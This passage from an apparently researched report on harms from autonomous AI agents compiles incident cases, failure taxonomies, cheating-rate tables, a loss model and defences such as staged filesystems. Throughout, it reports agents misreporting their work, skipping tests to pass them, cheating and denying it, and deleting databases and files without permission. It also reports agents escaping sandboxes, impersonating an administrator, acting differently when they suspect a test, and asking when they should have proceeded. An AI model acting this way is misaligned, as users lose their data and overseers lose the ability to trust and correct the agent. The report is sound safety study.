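*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes an earlier case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki unrelated to the company and used it as a message board while they solved tasks together. They made some of their edits under a name that imitated an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. In a few other cases from 2026, agents got past the limits meant to contain them and took unauthorized actions online. One of these was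 a British safety evaluation, which Stokel-Walker covers in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

### Reporting work that was not done

The harness records every tool call, but many products don't check the agent's final message against that record. The message can therefore list a step as completed when the agent only planned it, or tried it and failed.

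Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user's account of having an agent change 15 files. The agent reported that it had updated them all, but in one file it had defined a new function and never used it. The user discovered this only later. Like the missing refunds in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a false report does little damage at first, but it leads the user to stop supervising too soon.

The agent can also satisfy the check instead of the purpose behind it. Another user asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. A company that judged its support agent by how fast it resolved tickets found it closing them before customers had confirmed a fix. The reports in these cases agree with the official measure, so a manager who looks only at that measure will see an improvement.

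Files, logs and the state of any outside system the agent acted on are better evidence of what it did than the agent's account. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

When an agent writes software for many people, an unchecked error can spread to many applications. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Lovable, a service that builds applications from written descriptions. The agent wrote access-control code that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications shipped with the mistake before anyone noticed.

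### Running on without progress

The model may take a very long time to return the message that ends the agent loop. One user of the coding tool Cursor reported that an agent got stuck in a loop, apologizing 64 times and trying to stop itself 294 times. Each failed attempt added text about failing to the context the model used to choose its next step, which may have made the loop harder to leave.

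Agents can also make progress while using far more computation than the task needs. Another Reddit user watched an agent process 50 items by calling a language model separately for each, although an ordinary lookup would have been enough.

These failures usually waste time and money. A run limit or spending cap works better against them than against other open-domain failures, because it requires no judgement about what the agent is trying to do. It protects less well if the repeated step has serious consequences, such as sending an email, because an agent can do a lot of harm in the first 50 calls of a 1,000-call limit.

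### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* is the broadest catalogue of these failures. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 posts by 82,951 users in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected. They excluded outages, general complaints and cases where the model couldn't do the task.

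The researchers read posts to draft a list of failure types, then used a language model to search for types they had missed. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A language model applied it to the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts. The table gives each category's share of those instances.

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources (29.0%) | Runs on without progress | 15.4% |
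| | Uses far more resources than the task needs | 9.1% |
| | Stops before the task is complete | 4.5% |
| Adherence (26.8%) | Ignores an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| | Departs from the agreed or expected procedure | 11.5% |
| | Makes an unsuitable plan | 1.8% |
| | Fails to adapt when circumstances change | 0.5% |
| Misrepresentation (17.3%) | Misreports its own actions | 10.3% |
| | Misstates the condition of its working environment | 3.2% |
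| | Misstates which tools or abilities it has | 3.1% |
| | Misrepresents a source | 0.8% |
| Limits of autonomy (15.7%) | Does work outside the task | 7.5% |
| | Takes a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| | Bypasses a security or safety control | 1.3% |
| | Asks when it should have proceeded | 1.2% |
| | Acts outside its assigned role | 0.8% |
| | Creates unnecessary sub-agents or gives them too much access | 0.6% |
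| Social norms (6.8%) | Expresses too much confidence | 3.6% |
| | Gives in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% |
| | Flatters or apologizes excessively | 1.3% |
| | Judges its own work too favourably | 0.5% |
| Exposure of information (2.5%) | Discloses information without authorization | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization (1.9%) | Appears to succeed without meeting the user's aim | 1.9% |

The largest category of failure is continuing to run without making progress, ahead of ignoring instructions. The failures behind the best-known disasters are rarer, with consequential steps taken without permission making up 4.2% of instances and bypassed controls 1.3%.

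Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures fell from 31.4% to 20.7%, while the share of stopping and resource failures rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. The researchers suggest that models became better at following instructions, and that users responded by giving them longer tasks with more room for waste. This would fit the growth in Claude Code's longest turns. But shares of complaints must add up to 100%, so a fall in one share raises the others even if those failures became no more common.

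The 2.7% of posts that reported a failure is not a failure rate, because people post about what annoys or alarms them and seldom about an ordinary task that went well. The communities also lean heavily towards programming, and two of them, devoted to Claude and to models people run on their own computers, supplied 57% of the posts. On a sample of 95 posts, about 95% of the failures the classifier identified were correct, but it missed about a third of those that human annotators found.

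To learn how often people encounter each failure, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and answered questions about them, so 14 to 17 people rated each category. How common a failure was in the survey had almost no relation to its rank on Reddit (a Spearman correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Fifteen of 17 participants had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, a rare complaint on Reddit. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen an agent expose information.

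Participants rated severity from 1 to 5. Bypassed security controls scored highest, at 4.24, followed by exposed information, at 4.14. Agents that misstated their own tools scored lowest, at 1.83, followed by agents that asked too many questions, at 1.93. Across the categories, participants tended to think more severe failures were harder to notice, with a correlation of -0.61 between severity and ease of noticing.

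Mittal and colleagues interpret this to mean that severity depends on how little of an agent's behaviour a user can see, not on how much the agent does. The survey supports only part of that, because it didn't vary how much the agent did and so cannot rule out that severity also rises with the amount of unsupervised work. The ratings are also opinions about brief stories, and participants may have judged a failure more serious because the story made it sound hard to detect. The finding still matters for supervision because, if users are right about which failures are hard to see, the errors they catch while watching an agent will tend to be the milder ones.

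People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less severe than people who only found it plausible. They may have learned that such failures are manageable, or met only mild versions. One participant discarded all the agent's changes, redid the work by hand and still rated the failure only slightly serious. People who had experienced the failure were also more likely to respond by rewriting their instructions or checking the work themselves, while the others more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions. Rewriting instructions is quicker, but instructions were the safeguard that failed in the Replit case.

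The survey's 73 participants, about three-quarters of whom worked in software engineering or research, don't represent users in general. A first-time user running an agent on a family computer might notice far less. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office tasks, to clean up a desktop. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

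Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them, minor in 38.1%, significant in 17.1% and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Destructive actions appear in 17.2% of the reports. Nobody has verified the reports, and they have the same bias towards memorable events as Reddit posts, but most describe losses that users could recover from.

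### How often current models cheat or cross a boundary

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, publishes more recent rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

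| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated most, also completed the most tasks correctly in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, where the agents had fixed business tools. The two tests differ in many ways, but a company that picked the model for its success with refunds and then gave it a shell could find that it cheats.

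The score counts every cheat equally, so a lower rate means fewer incidents and not necessarily milder ones.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded only how often it used credentials or files from outside. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), it did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. These figures measure whether an agent stays within its authorization scope when it can reach more than that scope allows, as most agents with stored passwords can. They exclude cheating and misreporting inside the sandbox, so they are not comparable with Gray Swan's figures.

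The drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, but Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model is more careful when it identifies a possible test, the rate in ordinary work could be higher than 3.1%.

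## How severity grows with steps, reach, speed and irreversibility

To compare the harm the three kinds of agent do, we need to know how often errors occur, how many get through, and how much damage each of those does.

### A simple loss model

The expected loss of a task is the average loss over many tasks of the same kind. A simple model multiplies four factors:

expected loss = N × p × u × L

N is the number of consequential steps in the task, and p is the chance that a given step goes wrong. The factor u is the chance that no person, check in the harness or later step by the agent stops an error before it does damage. L is the average loss from an error that is not stopped in time.

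N grows with the length of the task, so it is usually highest for open-domain agents. The chance of missing an error depends mostly on autonomy, because a person who sees every step has more opportunities to intervene than one who reads a log the next morning. L depends on the agent's reach and on whether anyone can undo the damage. The error rate depends mainly on the model and the difficulty of the work. It may well be higher for open-ended tasks, but the example holds it at 1% to show the effect of the other factors. All the figures are invented.

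| | Retrieval-and-respond | Bounded-action | Open-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential steps (N) | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Chance of error per step (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of not catching an error (u) | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Average loss per uncaught error (L) | 100 | 200 | 1,049.50 |
| Expected loss per task | 0.10 | 5 | about 840 |

The retrieval agent has one consequential step, which is giving an answer that a person may act on. For the open-domain agent, 99% of uncaught errors cause a loss of 50 and 1% cause a loss of 100,000, so the average loss per uncaught error is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,049.50. Its expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,049.50, or about 840.

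That is roughly 8,400 times the retrieval agent's expected loss. The larger number of steps contributes a factor of 100, the weaker checking a factor of 8, and the higher loss per error a factor of about 10.5. Only the loss per error is severity in the strict sense, since the other two factors make uncaught errors more frequent. Anyone who saw only the totals could easily mistake a rise in frequency for a rise in severity. With real figures, the split could be very different.

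### Where the open-domain loss comes from

About 95% of the open-domain agent's expected loss comes from the 1% of uncaught errors that each cause a loss of 100,000. Its typical uncaught error causes a loss of 50, half as much as the retrieval agent's. The worst failures can therefore become much more severe from one level to the next even when the typical failure becomes less severe.

A trial can easily miss this. In the example, a large loss occurs in about one task in 125. A company that tried the agent on 50 tasks would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no large loss. The average loss in its records would then be about 40 per task, around a twentieth of the true average.

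The next table shows how the open-domain agent's expected loss responds to different measures.

| Change | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|
| None | about 840 |
| Halve the error rate to 0.5% | about 420 |
| Catch 60% of errors instead of 20% | about 420 |
| Add a backup that cuts the large loss to 1,000 | about 48 |
| Add the same backup, but it fails in one large loss out of ten | about 127 |
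| Remove the access that makes the large loss possible, so that every error costs 50 | 40 |

Halving the error rate would take a much better model, and it reduces the loss far less than an ordinary backup does. This result depends on the rare large loss. If every uncaught error caused a loss of 50, a backup would make little difference, and only fewer errors or better checking would reduce the loss much further.

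The example also uses the same catch rate for small and large errors. This is probably too optimistic, because the users Mittal and colleagues surveyed tended to think severe failures were harder to notice. If nobody caught any large errors, the expected loss would rise to about 1,040.

Averaging also gives one loss of 100,000 the same weight as 2,000 losses of 50, although the single loss could put a small company out of business. An operator should therefore look at the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

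### Whether errors are independent and equally likely

Multiplying the number of steps by the chance of error at each step gives the average number of errors per task, whether or not the errors are independent. If 100 steps each have a 1% chance of going wrong, the average is one error per task. If the errors are independent, 63% of tasks contain at least one (1 − 0.99^100). If errors cluster, fewer tasks go wrong, but each of those contains more errors on average and probably does more damage.

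The model adds losses together, but the total harm is sometimes smaller or larger than the sum. Deleting the same file twice does no more harm than deleting it once. Deleting either an original or its backup does little harm if the other copy is safe, but an agent that deletes both can destroy years of work.

The assumption of a constant error rate has received more attention, mostly because of data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR times people on its tasks, most of them in software, and uses those times to calculate an agent's 50% time horizon. This is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

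Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, again in human time. Its success rate would then fall with task length in the same way that a radioactive material decays:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The agent could reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

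The curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part means failing the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

A constant failure rate did not fit the data perfectly, though. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate predicts a gap of about three times. Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline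 as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the constant rate was probably wrong.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies that it completes nine-minute tasks 99% of the time. With a Weibull curve and a k of 0.6, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain. Anyone who lets an agent manage a live database needs reliability well above 99%, and the data provide very little evidence about that range.

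Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks are easy, half are hard, and each group has its own constant failure rate. As tasks get longer, agents soon stop succeeding at the hard ones, and almost all the remaining successes come from the easy ones. The combined curve then flattens, just as it would if agents became more reliable as they went along. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

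To test whether a longer task causes more errors in its early steps, Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in one model and about half in the other.

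The experiment used small models doing sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that use tools. But it gives a reason to doubt that an error rate measured on short tasks will hold on long ones. When Zhao supplied the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, errors returned to the level of a short task. As a partial remedy, an operator could similarly split a long job into short ones and check each result before starting the next.

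### Errors that cause more errors, and errors the agent corrects

Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models were given a list of words, each with a number, and then had to keep a running total as one word was named per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistake had fallen below 50%.

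The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the next answer became. Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the context also lowered accuracy. Larger models were just as susceptible to their own errors, but models that reason at length before answering were not. Most leading agents now run on reasoning models, so this effect may matter less than it did.

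Self-correction works in the other direction, lowering u in the loss model. Ord's constant-rate model and a simple formula that Sinha and colleagues use for illustration both treat any error as final, but real agents often get an error message, see what went wrong and try again. METR's researchers found in 2025 that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than GPT-4 had, instead of repeating the failed action. Self-correction helps a lot with a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but it doesn't help with an email sent to the wrong customer, which the agent can't take back.

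### What time horizons imply about harm

Time horizons have grown so quickly that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more. In November 2026, METR published results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Progress was weaker where success depended on judgement. The models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

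The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. An agent therefore improves much more when its horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours than when it grows from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

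Horizons on real work may also be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with internal data from two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A horizon measures whether an agent completes a task, so even an exact figure would be of little use for judging harm. An agent may give up after an hour without damaging anything, or it may complete the task but delete unrelated files along the way, as some agents did in the *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* tests.

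In an extreme case, METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. A company worried about damage would learn more from what the model did when it cheated than from any of these estimates.

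The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many consequential steps it involves. A report that would take an analyst ten hours may involve only one consequential step, when somebody acts on it, while a command that takes a programmer a few seconds to type can delete thousands of files.

Longer horizons affect harm indirectly, by encouraging people to delegate more. Under the constant-rate assumption, Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of no error as ln(0.5) divided by the natural logarithm of its accuracy per step. An error rate of 1% gives about 69 steps, and 0.5% gives about 138. If a user responds to this improvement by doubling the length of tasks, the number of errors per task stays the same. In the worked example, halving the error rate and then doubling the steps from 100 to 200 brings the expected loss back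 to 840. Each task then does twice as much work but is no safer than before.

### How speed reduces the chance to intervene

People can limit the damage from an error only if they notice it and act before the damage is complete. When an error does damage gradually, the loss is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time until someone stops the agent. If an agent corrupts ten customer records a minute and an employee checks every half hour, it can ruin 300 records between checks. At 1,000 records a minute, it can ruin 30,000, and checking twice as often would halve either number.

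More frequent checks don't help if a single command does all the damage. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, during which the car rental companies that use PocketOS's software could not see their bookings. An employee watching the agent would have had little time to read the command, understand it and respond.

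*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes another fast deletion, which nobody has independently verified. In September 2026, a developer told a Claude Code agent to change only a test copy of some files, but the agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the originals in 103 seconds. The cause seems to have been a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a path that looked like part of the copy led to the originals.

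At these speeds, a person can prevent the loss only by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. Once the agent has acted, the size of the loss depends on whether anyone can reverse what it did.

### How often people can recover their files

The best evidence on reversibility comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (April 2026), in which Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied agents that damaged or leaked files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and the rest as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They analysed the consequences of the 207 incidents and exploits.

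The table covers only the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Total, permanent loss | 23% |
| Partial, permanent loss | 17% |
| Recovery with substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Easy recovery, for example with a version control command | 31% |

In 40% of these reports, at least some of the harm was permanent. The true share among all such accidents is probably lower, because someone who quickly restores a file has little reason to report it. The exploits also include attacks that harmed nobody. Still, the study shows that permanent loss is not a freak outcome when an agent can write to a user's files.

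Noticing the damage quickly was often not enough. Where the reports said when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately. But in 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. This limits how much self-correction can help, since an agent won't repair damage it has not detected.

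Reach also affected severity. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Project folders are often under version control, which can restore lost files, but personal files such as family photographs usually aren't.

### Backups inside and outside the agent's reach

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. While he was away, Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps earlier versions of files on its own servers. Cross notes that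 Claude could not reach this history.

PocketOS was less well protected, because the agent reportedly deleted the company's backups along with the live database. The founder at first announced that three months of reservations were gone, but PocketOS recovered its data two days after the deletion.

Neither agent had permission to delete what it deleted, and a request to renumber pages is ordinarily harmless. The consequences differed largely because of where the backups were stored. Backups that protect against disk failure may not protect against an agent that can delete them.

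Programmers often treat Git, the most widely used version control system, as a backup. Zhong and colleagues explain why this is risky. Git covers only selected files in a project, and programmers commonly set it to ignore large files and files that contain secrets. It also stores its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where the agent can delete it. The agent in the unverified 48,000-file case reportedly deleted the local Git history too.

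A conventional backup also restores only the data that existed when it ran. If the online shop copies its order table every night and an agent wipes the table at six in the evening, the shop loses most of a day's orders.

### Snapshots and staged changes

A snapshot records the state of a set of files at one moment, so that a user or an agent can return to it. If the harness takes a snapshot after every command, it can undo a bad command without losing the hours of good work before it.

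Staging keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until a person accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that combines staging with snapshots. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store, and when the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as deleted. The agent still sees the files with its changes applied, so it can keep working and run its tests.

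After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. This matters because the text of a command may not reveal its effects. For example, a routine instruction to build a program can run a hidden script that alters settings elsewhere on the computer. If the agent recognises an unwanted change, it can return to the previous snapshot and try another method. The agent cannot commit its changes to the real files, so at the end the user reviews the net changes and either commits or discards them.

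Agents using YoloFS detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the goal, so the agent kept them, but the user could still reject them before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it, at 99%, and interrupted the user less. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate reliably how often agents correct themselves. Staging depends less on that rate, because the original files survive even if the agent notices nothing, but it still depends on the user reading the list of changes before accepting them.

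Staging therefore lets the user review what a command did after it runs, instead of having to predict what it will do at an approval gate. The agent can keep working in the meantime.

### What nobody can undo

Secret leaks made up 17% of the cases in the filesystem study. Restoring a file does not undo a leak, because the outsider still knows what the file contained. Replacing a leaked password prevents later misuse but does not reverse what an attacker has already done with it. Patients cannot replace leaked medical records at all. For this reason, YoloFS handles secrets differently from edits and asks the user before the agent reads a protected file.

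Sent messages are equally permanent once somebody has read them. A developer can hold outgoing email in a queue for an hour so that an employee has time to cancel a mistake, but that delay would be acceptable for a newsletter and not for an urgent reply. A payment is a little easier to reverse, but usually only if the recipient or the bank cooperates.

A filesystem on the user's computer also has no control over other computers, so it cannot hold back a command that tells a hosting company to delete a database. The hosting company could offer its own staging, for instance by keeping deleted databases for a week before erasing them. Losing data can also do harm before the data is restored. PocketOS got its records back, but its customers had spent 30 hours without their bookings.

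Suppose that in the worked example, half of the large losses come from leaks and the other half from deletions. A backup cuts the loss from a deletion from 100,000 to 1,000 but doesn't reduce the loss from a leak, so the expected loss falls from about 840 to about 444 instead of 48. To reduce the expected loss much further, the operator would have to restrict which secrets the agent can read or where it can send them.

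## What incident records show about autonomy and harm

The loss model used invented figures, and records of real failures are the obvious source of better ones. If severity rises with autonomy, incidents should be worse when agents work alone than when they are closely supervised. Several research groups published evidence on this in autumn 2026, but the number most likely to be quoted from their results is easy to misread.

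### Harm by autonomy in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues released in September 2026, contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and that month. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those involve realized harm. The other records mostly concern driverless vehicles, attacks on an AI system, and people who acted on an AI system's output.

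The researchers labelled each record by the most independent action the agent took during the event, regardless of what its maker advertised. An assistant responds to a user's request, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack. An approval-gated agent needs confirmation before a consequential step. A semi-autonomous agent issues several consequential commands within a task a user has delegated, as Replit's coding agent did. A fully autonomous agent runs continuously without anyone approving its actions, like a 2022 bot that chose and published its own social media posts.

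The table shows how many records in each group involve realized harm, divided by how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
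| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The bottom row doesn't establish that full autonomy makes harm almost seven times as likely, because the rows above it don't show that pattern within each type of record. Among attacks in real use and safety failures, harm occurred in 6 of 7 assistant records, 2 of 2 approval-gated records, 40 of 52 semi-autonomous records and 30 of 33 fully autonomous records. These shares are high at every level and do not rise steadily. Among vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations, harm was almost absent at every level.

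The groups differ mainly in the kinds of events they contain. Vulnerability disclosures and demonstrations make up 76 of the 83 assistant records but 26 of the 59 fully autonomous ones. Security researchers can test a popular office assistant and report a flaw before anyone exploits it, whereas an unattended agent probably comes to public notice more often because it has broken something.

This is called confounding. The way an event became public is related to both the autonomy label and the outcome, so the two appear connected even if neither affects the other. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every autonomy group had the same mix of events. The results were 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

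The recalculation doesn't prove that autonomy has no effect, either. Some of the approval-gated figures rest on one or two records. More seriously, an event usually enters the registry as a safety failure because something went wrong. If autonomy makes failures more likely to do damage before anyone notices, it will also increase the number of safety failures in the registry, and adjusting for the mix of events will remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Kumar and colleagues therefore describe their comparison as a diagnosis of where the records came from, not a causal adjustment.

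### Missing deployments and missing severity

Even without confounding, an incident registry could not be used to calculate the risk of using an agent, because nobody has counted the agents that caused no incident. Ten harmful incidents would be alarming among a thousand unattended agents but not among a million assistants, and the registry would contain ten records in either case.

The registry's label for realized harm also doesn't measure severity, because it is only a yes or no. A small unwanted purchase, the loss of a company's database and a malware campaign with thousands of victims each count as one record. Kumar and colleagues left reversibility and financial loss out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. The 54% figure is therefore the share of published records that involve any harm, whether minor or severe.

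The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, grades the severity of 1,498 incidents on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm and loss of privacy. A higher rating means worse harm, but not by any fixed amount, so adding the ratings up or using them as losses in a calculation isn't valid.

The registry also depends heavily on a few sources. Removing one security research website's records raised the overall share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people perceive the risk.

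### Twelve kinds of failure at low and high autonomy

In a Carnegie Mellon University study published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the form that each kind of failure took at different levels of autonomy, without calculating rates. They used 695 incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each contribution the system made. The other 242 were high autonomy, meaning that the agent led the work while a person only delegated it, approved proposals or watched. An agent with an approval gate can therefore count as highly autonomous in this study, although the registry places it near the bottom.

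The researchers found 12 kinds of failure, and all 12 occurred at both levels. An incident can involve more than one.

| Failure | Low | High | Usual form at low autonomy | Usual form at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | 63 | 25 | A chatbot misleads the person it is talking to about what it is | Other people mistake the agent's actions for those of a person or company |
| Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | An answer credits the wrong source | Material passes through hidden steps, and nobody can trace it |
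| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | The user misses one action or setting | The user cannot follow a background task |
| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | Someone relies on an output that looks correct | The agent builds later steps on its error |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | One output goes beyond the request | The agent acts on accounts or people outside the request |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | The user's corrections have no effect | The agent breaks a limit set in advance, or the user can only switch it off |
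| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | The output reaches its audience immediately | The damage is complete before anyone can respond |
| Failed intervention | 25 | 17 | A chatbot persists after the user objects | An agent keeps acting after a command to stop |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | A false statement cannot be corrected for good | The action destroys what recovery would need |
| Behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | A chatbot adapts to past conversations in unwanted ways | A series of decisions moves away from the goal |
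| Overextended authority | 16 | 28 | A system discloses data after permission has ended | An agent uses a person's permissions for decisions that person never made |
| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | The user relies on a chatbot for emotional support | The user stops supervising |

An agent's level of autonomy affects who it misleads. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists and invented licence numbers, which misled the person in the conversation. A highly autonomous agent can mislead a much wider audience. A bot running on GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week, including some about suicide, and readers took it for a human.

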